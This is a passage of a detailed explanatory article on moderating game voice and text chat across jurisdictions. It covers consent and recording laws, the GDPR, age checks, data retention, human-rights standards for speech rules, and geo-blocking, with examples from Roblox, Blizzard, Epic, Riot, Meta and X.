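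The safer course is to notify all ten players before their microphones open, and to notify anyone who joins halfway through. *Wiretap Laws in the United States*, a note by the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend, says that the strictest standard generally applies when a call crosses state lines. The operator may be wrong about where players are, so it might as well show the notice in every room, which takes up one line on the screen. A player who refuses can stay in the match without voice chat while the other nine keep talking.

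Section 201 of Germany's Criminal Code makes it a crime to record someone's non-public speech without authorisation. Speech in a lobby open to any stranger may count as public, but speech in a party of friends probably doesn't. EU rules on the confidentiality of communications also restrict listening in without users' consent. They exclude services in which chat is only a minor feature, and the EU's telecoms code mentions chat in online games as a possible example.

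### What EU data protection law adds

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers nearly anything a company does with data about an identifiable person, including analysing a voice and discarding it a second later. The operator needs a lawful basis for that analysis. Consent is a weak basis here because the GDPR requires people to give it freely, and a player who would lose voice chat by refusing can reasonably complain that he had no free choice.

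The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, recommended another basis for moderation that no law requires. The consultation draft of its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025) considered "legitimate interests" the most suitable. The operator must have a legitimate aim, such as protecting users from illegal content, and must need the data because no less intrusive method would work as well. The players' interests must not outweigh the aim. The EDPB told companies to consider whether users would expect the processing and whether it involves children. The same line on the screen can therefore count as consent in Washington State, while in Germany it only informs players, which the GDPR also requires.

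Data minimisation, the duty to use no more personal data than necessary, limits how much audio an operator can keep and for how long. The draft said that detecting illegal content should involve no personal data where possible, which was unrealistic for voice chat. EDPB (2026), a report on the consultation, says the final version acknowledges that personal data is often necessary.

The German player's message is more sensitive to store than the slogan because it reveals his sexual orientation, which the GDPR gives special protection, as it does health and religion. One respondent to the consultation argued that applying these protections to data that platforms process incidentally could hinder the removal of harmful content. But a file of players reported for "LGBT content" that listed their countries could seriously harm any of them in Russia if it leaked. The operator should close the complaint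 about the German player's message without building such a file.

Article 22 of the GDPR generally prohibits fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Masking a swear word wouldn't normally qualify, but a permanent ban that takes away years of a player's purchases might. The draft guidelines treat a decision as automated even when a person approves it, if that person has no meaningful role or "draws strongly" on the system's recommendation. So the human review that Härting recommends for permanent bans helps only if reviewers examine the evidence and are free to reject the system's recommendation.

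This matters for the shooter Call of Duty, whose publisher, Activision, uses ToxMod to analyse voice chat. GamesRadar's *Call of Duty now uses AI to find and ban jerks* reported at the launch in 2023 that the tool submits reports with a category and a severity rating, and that Activision decides what to do. Whether Activision's role in the decision takes a ban outside Article 22 depends on how closely the company follows the rating.

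Article 22 has an exception for decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. In its final guidelines, adopted in September 2026, the EDPB recognises content moderation as a matter of substantial public interest and treats the Digital Services Act as providing such safeguards. Operators can now defend automated removal of illegal content more easily. But the change is in the chapter on reports of illegal content, so an operator that automatically bans someone only for breaking a house rule should not rely on it too heavily. The other exceptions, for explicit consent and for decisions necessary for a contract, come with a right to human intervention.

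### Voiceprints and children's voices

Under the GDPR, a voice recording counts as specially protected biometric data only when the operator processes it to identify someone uniquely, for instance by comparing it with the voices of banned players. A classifier can sort speech into abusive and acceptable without identifying the speaker.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act is unusually strict. A company must get a written release before it collects a voiceprint or a scan of face geometry. It must destroy the data once the purpose for collecting it has been met or three years after the person last dealt with the company, whichever comes first. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Voice matching could catch banned players who return under new accounts, but the system has to analyse every voice in the room to find them, and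 for most games the risk outweighs the benefit.

In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act treats a voice recording of a child under 13 as personal information, and a company normally needs a parent's verifiable consent to collect it. Amendments in 2025 added voiceprints and facial templates to the definition of personal information and barred companies from keeping children's data indefinitely. In the EU, a service that relies on consent must get it from a parent if the child is below an age that each country sets between 13 and 16.

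Operators have good reasons to collect less from children, but they also want more evidence when someone abuses a child. Epic Games, which makes Fortnite, chose to collect more evidence. According to its *Voice and Text Reporting in Fortnite*, the system that captures audio for reports is always on in voice chats that include anyone under 18. A child who doesn't want to be recorded can mute the microphone or turn off voice chat.

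### Four ways to handle voice

*Hearing The Problem* (2025), a business-school case study from NYU Stern, reports that most publishers have been reluctant to police voice chat proactively, citing players' expectations of privacy and the technical difficulty. Publishers that want usable evidence have to decide how much to record and when.

Riot asks for consent on entry and records everyone. It keeps all VALORANT voice chat for at least 24 hours, seven days if someone files a report, and generally up to two years if it imposes a penalty. In some regions a notice lets players refuse recording, but those who refuse can't keep using voice chat. Activision analyses speech as it happens. Its *Player Safety & Positive Play* (2025) lists six languages and regions in the Americas, Europe and Africa, with Australia and New Zealand to follow.

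This gives an adjudicator the best evidence, because the operator can hear what came before the remark and find abuse that nobody reported. The consent is less convincing. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA) sees "serious issues" with assuming that anyone who uses chat agrees to recording. Players may also have agreed to less monitoring than they get. In *Updating the Privacy Notice and Terms of Service*, Riot Games promised that it would not actively monitor live voice chat and would review it only after a report, but a Riot support page describes systems that detect spoken abuse and automatically restrict the speaker.

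An operator that starts recording only after a report will miss the remark that prompted it. Epic therefore has each player's device hold roughly the last five minutes of conversation in memory (Epic Games, *Technical blog*, 2023). The game divides speech into packets of about 60 milliseconds and signs each one with a key tied to the speaker's account. If a player files a report, the device uploads the buffer, and Epic checks the signatures before moderators listen. If nobody reports anything, new audio replaces the old, and closing the game erases it all. Xbox instead has the player capture the last 60 seconds, and the clip stays on the console for 24 hours of online time while the player decides whether to send it (Xbox, *Responsible Gaming*, 2023).

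The signatures make it hard to fake a clip or blame the wrong account, although they can't show who was speaking. The short window is a larger weakness. If the German player had goaded the Californian ten minutes before the slogan, neither system would have a recording of it. A victim who is upset or very young may also take longer than five minutes to report.

Consent laws still matter when audio is only buffered on a device, because buffering is a form of recording. Epic shows players whether the feature is on, and it is always on in public game channels. In private parties of adult friends, it stays on unless all of them turn it off, whereas an all-party consent law lets any one of them block recording. Epic expects anyone who objects to mute themselves or leave. This may be enough to establish consent in Pennsylvania, where courts find consent when people knew, or should have known, about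 the recording.

A model could instead run on the player's own device, mute or warn him, and discard the audio at once. This sharply reduces privacy risks, but leaves the operator with only a label, a score and a time. If the Californian says the label is wrong, nobody can check it against the audio. The design suits a brief mute, where a mistake does little harm, but should not be used to support a ban. Discarding the audio also doesn't avoid every recording law. Alabama's, for example, covers using a device to overhear a conversation as well as to record it.

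Without a recording, the operator has only reports, witnesses and the player's history. That is enough to stop matching two players with each other, but a ban would be hard to justify because friends can agree on a false story.

For public rooms of strangers, a rolling buffer with a clear notice seems the best of these designs, because audio leaves the players' devices only when somebody complains. But it does little for a child who doesn't complain. Automatic reporting, which Epic uses in text chat, could supplement it. Epic's software reports suspected child endangerment, self-harm and threats of real-world violence, and moderators suspend the account's communication while investigators review the case. The software runs in public channels and wherever a minor is present, but not in private chats between adults.

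### Age checks as evidence

Everyone in the invented lobby is registered as an adult. If a child were present, a different Russian rule might apply to the message about the husband, and privacy law would set different requirements for a recording. The operator therefore also needs evidence of users' ages.

In January 2026, Roblox began requiring users worldwide to complete an age check before using chat. A user can take a video selfie, from which a model estimates their age, or show an identity document if they are old enough. Roblox then assigns them to an age group and mostly limits chat to people in the same or neighbouring groups. A selfie doesn't reliably establish the age of the person using the account. A 17-year-old may look 19, an older brother can sit in front of the camera, and someone can buy an account on which another person has completed the check.

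Roblox then accepted similar duties in an April 2026 agreement with the US state of Alabama. The Attorney General's *Settlement Agreement* required Roblox, from 1 May 2026, to block chat for every user until they passed an age check that relied on more than a self-reported age. Roblox must also restrict chat between adults and users under 16 unless they are "Trusted Friends", and it may not encrypt communications involving minors. Roblox agreed to pay up to $12.2 million and could owe another $5 million for a serious breach in the first year.

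The agreement defines a user as any user of Roblox, without limiting the term to Alabama. Taken literally, that definition extends one state's settlement to chat in Brazil and Germany, although Roblox had already adopted the worldwide check by the time of the settlement. If another US state obtains materially stronger protection for minors within four years, Alabama can claim the same terms.

Alabama also requires Roblox to correct the age on an account after a check. This may conflict with the EDPB's final *Guidelines 3/2025* (2026), which say that platforms should not permanently store the result of an age estimate on the basis of the Digital Services Act's child-protection article alone. The EDPB added the word "alone" after respondents to the draft objected that a platform cannot adjust a child's settings as she grows up unless it keeps a record of her age. It accepted that another legal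 basis might justify keeping the result. Roblox can probably satisfy both authorities by finding such a basis. The Alabama agreement cannot serve as a "legal obligation", because the GDPR recognises only obligations under EU law or the law of a member state.

### When one law says delete and another says keep

The Alabama settlement requires Roblox to make its vendors delete age-check data as soon as reasonably practicable. It also requires Roblox to preserve an account's content when police ask under the federal Stored Communications Act, and to discuss extensions beyond the usual 90 days. These duties mostly cover different data, but once a vendor has deleted a selfie, nobody can use it to check whether an adult used a child's face to enter a children's chat group.

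The two duties are more likely to conflict when they concern the same clip. Suppose the lobby's operator deletes audio as Epic does, after 14 days or when the penalty ends, whichever is later, and bans the Californian for three days. On day five, the German player asks the operator to erase the clip, which also contains his voice. On day ten, an American police force investigating the Californian over threats made elsewhere asks the operator to preserve everything on the Californian's account.

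The GDPR lets the operator refuse erasure if it needs the clip for a legal claim, but a foreign police request doesn't by itself create an exception. The operator also can't keep every conversation in case police want one later. The EDPB's draft cites a 2023 ruling against Meta in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a private company cannot, in principle, claim a legitimate interest in collecting data for law enforcement. An order under EU or national law, however, can require the operator to keep data. From August 2026, the EU's e-Evidence Regulation lets authorities order providers to preserve specific data for 60 days, with a possible extension.

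Operators usually resolve this conflict with a legal hold. They move the requested clip to restricted storage, record who asked for it and when the hold ends, and let everything else expire on schedule. If the system separates speakers, as Epic's does, they can also erase one player's track and keep another's, but this may remove the provocation that an appeal depends on. If the clip involves a European's data, they can ask American police to request it through a treaty channel, but the clip may be due for deletion before that process finishes.

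Short deletion periods cause problems even when the police aren't involved. If the Digital Services Act's complaint rules cover the game, the German player has at least six months to challenge the operator's decision on his report. Under a 14-day rule, the audio will be gone for most of that time. Epic allows an extension of up to 14 days for an appeal against a sanction, but that can't restore a clip it has already deleted. Tying storage to the length of the penalty creates the opposite problem, because a permanent ban would justify keeping the recording forever. Riot's two-year limit is more sensible, but Riot keeps transcripts for seven years in Brazil and two elsewhere, so a conversation between players in Brazil and Chile could have two expiry dates.

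Some conflicts between laws have no ready exception. Illinois lets a company keep a voiceprint past its scheduled destruction date if a court has issued a valid warrant or subpoena, but a police preservation request is neither. Federal law would probably prevail over the Illinois law, but an operator can avoid the conflict by never creating voiceprints.

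## Choose a rule when the laws differ

The laws on the two lobby messages differ but don't conflict, so the operator can obey all of them, but it still has to decide what its players may say. It has five broad options. It can apply the strictest law to everyone or apply the law of its home country. It can use international human rights law to set its baseline, the rules it applies to every player everywhere. It can add local overlays, which are extra rules for players or viewers in one jurisdiction, to a baseline. Or it can refuse a country's demands and, if necessary, leave that country.

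The table shows what the moderator would do in the lobby under each policy, assuming that the operator is American and that Russia's propaganda ban covers the message about the husband.

| Policy | The Californian's Nazi slogan | The message about the husband |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest law for everyone | Banned for everyone, as in Germany | Deleted for everyone, as in Russia |
| Home-country law | Allowed | Allowed |
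| Human-rights baseline | Operator may ban it but need not | Allowed |
| Baseline with local overlays | Banned everywhere or only where the law requires it | Hidden from the player in Russia |
| Refusing or leaving | Depends on the operator's baseline | Delivered to everyone still in the game; Russia may block it |

### The strictest law for everyone

An operator that applies the strictest law to everyone needs only one rulebook and doesn't have to know where anyone is. Players can't use a VPN to avoid the rule, and all twelve people in the lobby can follow the same conversation. According to *Regional Considerations*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association, large platforms often match the strictest law in their major markets when other countries don't object. For example, many platforms ban children under 13 in every country because of the US children's privacy law.

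Enforcing every country's rules everywhere blocks many lawful messages when countries forbid different things. Suppose five countries each have a rule that catches 2% of messages, and the rules are independent, so a message that breaks one is no more or less likely to break another. A message passes all five with probability 0.98^5, or about 0.904, so an operator that enforces all five everywhere blocks about 9.6% of messages. Each player's own law would have blocked only 2%, so nearly four-fifths of what the filter blocks is lawful where that player lives. With twenty such countries, the operator would block about a third of all messages.

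The 2% figure is invented, and real rules overlap. If all five rules caught exactly the same messages, the operator would block 2% of messages. If no message broke more than one rule, it would block 10%, so assuming independence gives a total close to the worst case. Suppose instead that 1% of messages break all five rules, as serious threats might, and that each rule catches another 1% independently. The operator would then block about 5.9%.

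How much speech an operator removes by enforcing every country's law depends on what the countries disagree about. A fifth law against threats bans little that the first four don't. But hardly any message breaks both Germany's ban on Nazi symbols and Russia's ban on LGBT propaganda, so enforcing both removes almost as many messages as the two bans would separately, added together. Classifier mistakes also add up, even when the laws overlap. If an operator runs a separate classifier for each of five rules, and each wrongly flags 1% of innocent messages independently of the others, together they flag 4.9%.

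These averages don't show which players a rule burdens. Most players could go years without noticing a ban on mentioning a same-sex partner, but the German player would run into it whenever he talked about his evening.

*Content Moderation in the Metaverse Could Be a New Frontier* (Hine, 2023) warned that virtual worlds might adopt the most restrictive rules anywhere because that is technically and politically easiest. Hine accepts worldwide bans on pro-Nazi material, which people generally think improve everyone's experience, but considers a worldwide ban on LGBT content discriminatory. That distinction seems right, but an operator following the strictest law can't make it, because any country's ban would then apply everywhere. Combining every country's bans also produces rules stricter than any one country's law, which no electorate has chosen.

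### The law of the operator's home country

An operator knows its home law best and can defend its decisions in courts it understands. Applying that law everywhere also gives every player the same answer and leaves a foreign government less room to bargain over individual messages.

Home law, though, gives an American operator's moderator few grounds for removing content. A company that allowed everything the First Amendment protects would have to allow the slogan and most insults. American operators write much stricter house rules, and the rules they apply in other countries mostly reflect American taste.

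*Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) describes six online workshops that Blackwell held in June and July 2022 with 33 people from technology companies, universities and nonprofits. Moderation professionals there complained that companies apply the same policies across different countries. A Washington Post journalist said that people in the United States write most policies, which then apply all over the world. A Twitter researcher said that privacy and intimate imagery mean different things in Saudi Arabia and Finland, but that companies can't have policies specific to a country or culture.

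Another participant, who also moderates an online community, described a problem for any voice chat that includes Australians. The C-word is unacceptable in the United States but ordinary in Australia. Removing it imposes American manners on Australians, while allowing it leaves up a word that many people hear as misogynistic.

The participants were largely Western, white and highly educated, and Blackwell recruited many of the industry participants through existing contacts. The workshops are good evidence of what insiders at American companies worry about, but they can't show what players in Riyadh want.

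The home-country principle must also apply to operators based outside the United States. In 2020, players outside China found that the chat filter in Genshin Impact, a game made in Shanghai, masked the words "Taiwan" and "Hong Kong". Anyone who objects to that filter needs a better reason for an American company to apply American rules to users in Shanghai than where the company is based.

### The human-rights test

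The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that more than 170 states have joined, offers a standard that no single country wrote. Article 19 protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information across borders. A state may restrict that freedom only if the restriction passes a four-part test.

The first part, legality, requires a rule clear enough that people know in advance what it forbids, and precise enough that officials can't decide as they please. The restriction must also have a legitimate aim, which means protecting the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals. It must be necessary for that aim, so a state has to show a real connection between the speech and the harm. It must also be proportionate, which rules out a broad or harsh measure if a milder one would work.

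Article 19 lets states restrict some speech, and Article 20 requires them to prohibit some, including advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. The Rabat Plan of Action, a set of recommendations from UN-convened experts, lists six things to consider before calling speech incitement: the context, the speaker's standing, intent, the content and form of the speech, its reach, and how likely it is to cause harm. The United States joined the covenant with a reservation that keeps Article 20 from overriding the First Amendment.

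Russia's propaganda ban does badly on this test. In *Fedotova v. Russian Federation* (2012), the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, considered a woman's fine under a regional law for displaying posters near a school in Ryazan. One poster said that homosexuality was normal. The committee found that Russia had violated her freedom of expression because it hadn't given reasonable and objective grounds for restricting talk of homosexuality but not of heterosexuality. The regional law was supposed to protect minors, and the current ban is even harder to justify because it also covers speech to adults.

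The test is less decisive about the slogan. A sore loser taunting one opponent in front of ten other people probably isn't inciting anyone, so Article 20 wouldn't require a ban. Article 19 would probably allow one, to protect the rights of the people the slogan demeans. The test is better at ruling out bad restrictions than at choosing among defensible ones, so two operators could apply it honestly and reach opposite rules. This is the main objection to using it as a baseline.

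### Whether a game operator can apply it

The covenant binds states. Under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should respect human rights too, but the principles aren't law. Technology companies, rights groups, academics and investors developed a more specific standard, the Global Network Initiative (GNI), which began in 2008, according to its *Our Approach*. Under *The GNI Principles*, companies should comply with applicable law and respect international human rights wherever they operate. If a national law falls short of international standards, they should "avoid, minimize, or otherwise address" the harm.

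That wording gives companies a lot of discretion, and membership is voluntary. Ranking Digital Rights, which scores large technology companies on more than 300 aspects of their policies, found that the companies were stagnating on their human-rights commitments. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%.

An operator can adopt the legality requirement almost unchanged, and a case from the card game Hearthstone shows why it should. In October 2019, Ng Wai Chung, a professional player from Hong Kong known as Blitzchung, gave a post-match interview on the game's official broadcast. He wore goggles and a gas mask like those of the city's protesters and said, "Liberate Hong Kong. Revolution of our age" (Fortune, 2019).

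The publisher, Blizzard, removed him from the tournament, withheld his prize money, banned him from Hearthstone esports for a year and stopped working with both commentators. Its *Hearthstone Grandmasters Asia-Pacific Ruling* (2019) cited a rule against any act that, "in Blizzard's sole discretion", brings the player into disrepute, offends "a portion or group of the public" or damages Blizzard's image. A player can't tell in advance what such a rule forbids, since almost any political opinion offends some portion of the public.

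Days later, in *Regarding Last Weekend’s Hearthstone Grandmasters Tournament*, Blizzard restored the prize money and cut the player's ban to six months, with the same suspension for the commentators. Its president, J. Allen Brack, admitted that the process had been inadequate and too quick. He denied that Blizzard's relationships in China had influenced the decision, and said the company would have responded the same way to an opposing view.

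Few people could check that denial, because the rule would have allowed the ban for either reason. Hearthstone's account on the Chinese network Weibo had vowed to defend China's national dignity. According to MeinMMO's *Blizzard says*, Brack said that Blizzard's Chinese partner, NetEase, controlled the account. PC Gamer's *Bipartisan members of congress call on Blizzard to reverse Blitzchung punishment* reported that American politicians, including Ron Wyden and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, had signed a letter urging the company to reverse the punishment. Brack later apologised at the company's convention, but so vaguely that the few Chinese players who noticed assumed he was on China's side, according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese gamers think Blizzard supports them after vague apology*.

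A narrow rule that kept all politics out of post-match interviews, with a fixed penalty, would have been much easier to defend. It still wouldn't fit Article 19 neatly, because keeping a broadcast focused on the game isn't one of the aims listed there. The drafters were thinking of governments that can put people in prison. A chess server should be free to ban political argument, and a children's game should be free to ban swearing. An operator can reasonably restrict speech to serve the purposes of its own game if it announces the rule in advance and applies it evenly. It can keep the strict list of aims for restrictions that a government asks it to make.

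Proportionality suits games because an operator can mute a player for one listener or for one match, which a criminal court can't do. There are too many chat messages for anyone to weigh the Rabat factors for each one. An operator can instead apply them when it writes a rule, which the filter then enforces, and when it receives a government demand or hears an appeal over a serious penalty.

Rulings by Meta's Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that Meta set up to review its moderation, show how the test works in individual cases. The Board's rulings on particular posts bind the company. In April 2021 it decided a case about a Dutch family video in which a child met two adults dressed as Zwarte Piet, a figure from the Dutch Saint Nicholas tradition, with their faces painted black. The costume was lawful in the Netherlands, but Facebook had removed the video under its worldwide ban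 on blackface.

A majority of the Board upheld the removal. It found the rule clear enough and accepted protecting Black people from discrimination as a legitimate aim. It thought a milder measure, such as a warning label, wouldn't prevent the harm that builds up when many such images circulate. A minority saw too little evidence linking this video to any harm. Both groups applied the same test but disagreed about how much proof of harm its necessity step requires. A game operator would face the same question about an avatar in that costume.

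London's Metropolitan Police asked Meta to review a drill rap music video on Instagram, and Meta removed it as a veiled threat. In November 2022 the Board overturned the decision because it found too little evidence of a credible threat. It also criticised how the police request had influenced the outcome. The police hadn't obtained a court order, and Meta had enforced its own rule, so it removed the video worldwide, not only in Britain.

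### A baseline with local overlays

An overlay lets an operator obey a country's law without applying it to everyone else. Until January 2012, Twitter could follow a national limit, such as the German or French ban on pro-Nazi content, only by removing a post worldwide. That month it announced that it would start withholding posts in a single country, tell affected users when it could, and show readers when a post had been withheld (Twitter, 2012).

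X's *About country withheld content* describes much the same system today. Users can contest a decision to withhold content by replying to the notice or writing to the help centre. The tool is clearly better than worldwide deletion, but its later use is harder to judge.

The South China Morning Post reported that Twitter received a record number of government removal demands in one reporting period before Elon Musk bought the company. Japan, Russia, Turkey, India and South Korea sent 95% of all legal demands. Twitter acted on 54%, but that figure combines posts it withheld in particular countries with posts it made users delete, so it doesn't show how often the company kept a restriction local. X later complied with 68% of Turkey's requests and published less detail about them than Twitter had, according to *Turkey ranks second globally in requests for content removal from X*, a report by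 the Stockholm Center for Freedom, an advocacy group. X withheld only three accounts and twelve posts across the EU in 2025 under orders to remove terrorist content, according to its *TERREG Report 2025*.

Meta's *How we assess reports of content violating local law* sets out a fuller procedure. Staff first check a reported post against Meta's own rules and, if it breaks them, remove it everywhere. If it doesn't, lawyers check whether the request is valid and whether the post breaks local law. Meta then applies the four-part human-rights test. It considers, among other things, whether the post concerns politics or a matter of public interest, how widely it has spread and how free the country's press is. If Meta decides to act, it restricts the post only where the law applies and usually tells both the author and anyone who tries to view it.

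Meta adds a fifth consideration, "external risks", which includes the arrest of employees and the chance that a government will block or slow its services. These risks are real, but they don't affect whether a restriction is justified. A government can be powerful enough to get its way even when its demand fails every part of the human-rights test. Hine notes that in May 2023 Meta blocked 110 items alleging crimes and corruption by the Turkish government. The items didn't break Meta's rules, but Turkey had threatened to block Facebook.

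The drill case showed that the first step has a weakness too. If house rules are vague, a government can get a worldwide removal without showing that anyone broke the law. One of Blackwell's participants, a former product manager at Facebook and Twitter, recalled foreign governments asking for the removal of "fake accounts" that had only criticized them, and said managers sometimes told staff to comply "because we need to appease the government". An operator can guard against this by recording who reported each item and asking whether it would have enforced the rule if an ordinary player had complained.

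Copying these procedures into a game is also difficult because both companies designed theirs for individual requests. In 2012 Twitter called filtering posts in advance "neither desirable nor realistic". Meta says that by default it doesn't use local law as a basis for restricting posts automatically at scale. But a live chat filter has to restrict messages automatically to stop one before the player in Russia reads it. No lawyer sees the message, so a model has to predict whether a foreign court would call it propaganda. The filter will probably block far more than the law requires, because the operator risks a fine for missing an illegal message and loses little by hiding a harmless joke.

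Meta says that when a law forces it to restrict content automatically, it tries to interpret its obligation precisely, test and audit the results, check regularly whether the law still requires the restriction, notify users and publish the numbers. A game operator should take at least these steps for any overlay that a filter enforces. If it can't build an accurate overlay, it may do less damage by withdrawing a feature in that country, as Roblox did with chat in Russia. However, that silences many players who would never have broken the law.

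### Refusing or leaving

Hine thinks overlays will eventually fail in virtual worlds. Two players could stand side by side and see different surroundings, and an operator that hid signs of LGBT identity from Russian users would be editing other people's virtual bodies. Hine concludes that operators should accept separate worlds with different values. They should say how they will handle content that is illegal in some places, justify entering each market, and be ready to leave a market that becomes too restrictive rather than give in to threats of a ban.

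The argument is strong on bargaining, because a government that knows a company will never leave can keep asking for more. When critics attacked Musk in 2023 for restricting posts in Turkey, he replied that the alternative was to have Twitter "throttled in its entirety". That reasoning would justify complying with almost any demand, since blocking a platform always silences more people than deleting one more post. An operator with a limit it won't cross at least has a basis for refusing. Hine also points out that when Meta refused Russian demands to remove pro-Ukraine content, Russia had already blocked Facebook and had little left to threaten it with.

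In 2023 Hine observed that Roblox had millions of users in Russia and a game called "LGBTQ+ Hangout", and expected that any Russian action against the platform would probably cause international outrage. Russia later blocked it anyway. Hine was right that growing virtual worlds would clash with governments, but the prospect of outrage did not protect Roblox. By Hine's standard, Roblox's decision to comply and return without chat looks like capitulation, though a child in Kazan who wanted to see the world she had built might not care.

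The main objection to leaving is that players like her lose access and usually have no say over the law or the company's response. Most players in China lost World of Warcraft, Overwatch and several other games in January 2023, when Blizzard and NetEase failed to renew their licensing agreement. This was a commercial dispute, and the games returned in 2024, but it shows what players can lose when a company withdraws. Blizzard had offered games there through partners for nearly 20 years, according to Fortune (2022), so some players lost access to characters they had kept for much of their lives.

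When an operator closes a market, some players will find another way into the game. *Game Over* (Cahn and Enzer, 2023) recounts that in 2008, when a World of Warcraft expansion was long delayed in China, hundreds of thousands of players in China illegally moved to servers in Taiwan. The players sometimes overcame old divisions and sometimes made them worse. Nationalist and racist abuse filled the public channels, and the operator responded by censoring more of the chat. Closing a market may therefore just move its players to another market's servers, where they have less legal protection and the operator knows less about where they are.

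Leaving a country can also cut off the people whose freedom it is meant to defend. The Uncensored Library, a Minecraft server, holds articles that governments have banned, and Hine notes that players in any country can reach it. If Minecraft withdrew from every country that censors the press, the readers who most need the library would lose access to it.

An operator can refuse a demand without withdrawing from the country, and the government then has to decide whether to block the game. X's *Iran* says that the company has removed nothing in response to legal demands from Iranian authorities, who have blocked the service. People who get around such a block can still find their accounts, which they couldn't do if the company had closed them. Refusing is much harder for an operator with employees in the country, and Hine mentions laws that require local staff, whom a government can pressure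 or detain.

Some operators also leave a country to save money. TSPA describes local American news sites that blocked European readers because complying with the GDPR would have required expensive redevelopment. An operator with few players in a country may be tempted to present a similar financial decision as a stand for free expression. Global Network Initiative's *The Operation of the GNI Principles* lets each member decide whether to enter or leave a country and offers guidance on assessing the effects, so an operator should be able to show that it considered the players it would cut off.

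It is better for a game to start with a baseline that passes the human-rights test, add an overlay only where a law clearly applies and the country can enforce it, and leave a country only when an overlay can't contain the harm. Having to hide one message from one player in Russia is a poor reason to take a game away from millions. There would be a stronger reason to leave if Russia demanded the names of players who had mentioned a same-sex partner, because complying could put people in prison and no overlay would protect them.

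An operator still has to decide what belongs in the baseline, and any choice will disappoint some players. The Washington Post journalist in Blackwell's workshops advised companies to stop trying to please everybody and ask, "What are *your* values?" A product manager at Meta added that people have to respect the process behind decisions, even if they don't agree with every one. Blizzard lost that respect because it relied on a rule broad enough to justify any decision.

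## Limit a decision to one country

An operator that adds an overlay for Russia still has to decide how much of the game to change for players there. It could hide a single message from them or block them from the game entirely. The table lists five forms of geo-blocking, from mildest to most severe, and applies each to the message about the husband in the invented lobby.

| Form | What the operator restricts | Effect in the lobby |
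|---|---|---|
| Hiding content from viewers in a place | One message, for readers in Russia | The player in Russia doesn't see the message; the other eleven do |
| Stopping users in a place from doing something | What players in Russia may send, buy or display | None, because the author is in Germany |
| Switching off a feature | All chat for players in Russia | The player in Russia can play but can't read or send anything |
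| Separating servers by region | Who can meet whom | The player in Russia is in another lobby, with other players in Russia |
| Withdrawing the service | The whole game | The player in Russia can't play |

### Hiding messages and stopping actions

Hiding content works best when a law forbids showing something to people in a country and the operator can remove it from their view without affecting anything else. For example, on one player's screen, a game can easily leave out a typed message or draw an avatar's shirt without the flag on it.

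Speech is harder to limit to one country. Roblox's voice classifier needs up to 15 seconds, so an operator with a similar tool would have to delay every remark by that long for listeners in Russia, which would make voice chat useless in a fast match. Otherwise the operator would have to let the first remark through and then mute the speaker for those listeners, who would stop hearing his warnings about the enemy as well as his opinions.

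When a law covers what people in a country do, blocking the activity for users there is a suitable response. In 2018, Belgium's gambling regulator found that some loot boxes (paid packs with random contents) broke gambling law. Electronic Arts later stopped selling players in Belgium the currency used to buy such packs in its FIFA football games. They could still earn packs by playing, but opponents abroad could also buy them and perhaps field better teams.

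This kind of block would not have addressed either complaint in the lobby, because each remark was lawful where the player who made it lives. If an operator forbids the slogan only to players in Germany, they stop hearing it from each other but still hear it from players in other countries.

### When a teammate can't hear

Suppose 5% of a game's players are in a country where the operator has switched off chat, and the game fills ten-player lobbies at random. About 40% of lobbies (1 − 0.95^10) will include at least one player who can't chat. With 100-player lobbies, as in a battle royale, the share is over 99%.

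If the ten players form two teams of five, the probability that a team has at least one player without chat is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. In about 35% of matches, only one team has such a player, which puts that team at a disadvantage. This evens out over a season for most players, since their opponents are at a disadvantage as often as they are, but not for the players without chat, whose own team always has the disadvantage. In 77% of their matches, the opposing team doesn't share it.

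The 5% is invented, and real lobbies aren't random. Games tend to match people who are near each other to reduce delay, so players from a restricted country are more likely to meet one another. If the game matched them only with each other, just 5% of lobbies would contain any of them. In a real game, the share would probably be between 5% and 40%, and the operator can count the mixed lobbies in its match records before choosing a form of geo-blocking.

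It is better to give everyone in a mixed room a way to cooperate without chat than to keep the room equal by switching off chat for everyone. In the random case, switching it off would silence 40% of lobbies because of 5% of players. Many shooters have a "ping", a button that marks an enemy or an object on teammates' screens without any words for a moderator to judge. Pings won't replace a conversation about tactics, but they cover a good share of what people shout during a fight.

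The player who can't hear may not know he is missing anything. If three teammates warn him about an ambush and he walks into it, they may report him for refusing to cooperate. An adjudicator that reads the ordinary chat log will find three clear warnings and no answer. The log therefore has to record which messages each player could see or hear, and the adjudicator should check that before it blames anyone for ignoring them.

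Separate servers avoid mixed rooms, so one country's restrictions don't change conversations elsewhere. They suit a country whose laws affect much of what happens in the game and which has enough players to fill its own matches. But friends in different countries can no longer play together, and players in a small country wait longer for worse-balanced matches. Separate servers are therefore far too disruptive a response to a single speech law that players rarely break.

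### Roblox in the Middle East

In August 2025, Turkey, Qatar and Kuwait blocked Roblox within two weeks of one another, after earlier bans in Oman and Jordan. On 4 September, Roblox switched off several communication features, including in-game chat, "for all users in Arabic speaking countries in the Middle East region". The National's *Roblox suspends in-game chat in Middle East* lists twelve places, including the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Iraq, Lebanon and Yemen. The UAE's telecoms regulator and Roblox announced the change jointly. The public concern was that adults could use chat to groom children. According to The Law Reporters' *Roblox Temporarily Disables Chat for UAE Users*, the UAE suspension also covered games that rely on communication.

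Al Amir's *Roblox halts chat features in Saudi Arabia to boost child safety* reported that Roblox disabled both voice and text chat in the country, in coordination with its media regulator. Accounts differ on how freely the company acted. According to Arab News' *Roblox efforts made no difference to inappropriate content for children* (2025), the Saudi media minister, Salman Aldosari, told a press conference on 29 September about meetings on fixing violations or facing a possible block, after which Roblox removed chat and 300,000 games that broke the rules. Roblox's regional head, Mohamed El Sheakh, later called the switch-off a "proactive decision" that came out of close collaboration with regulators.

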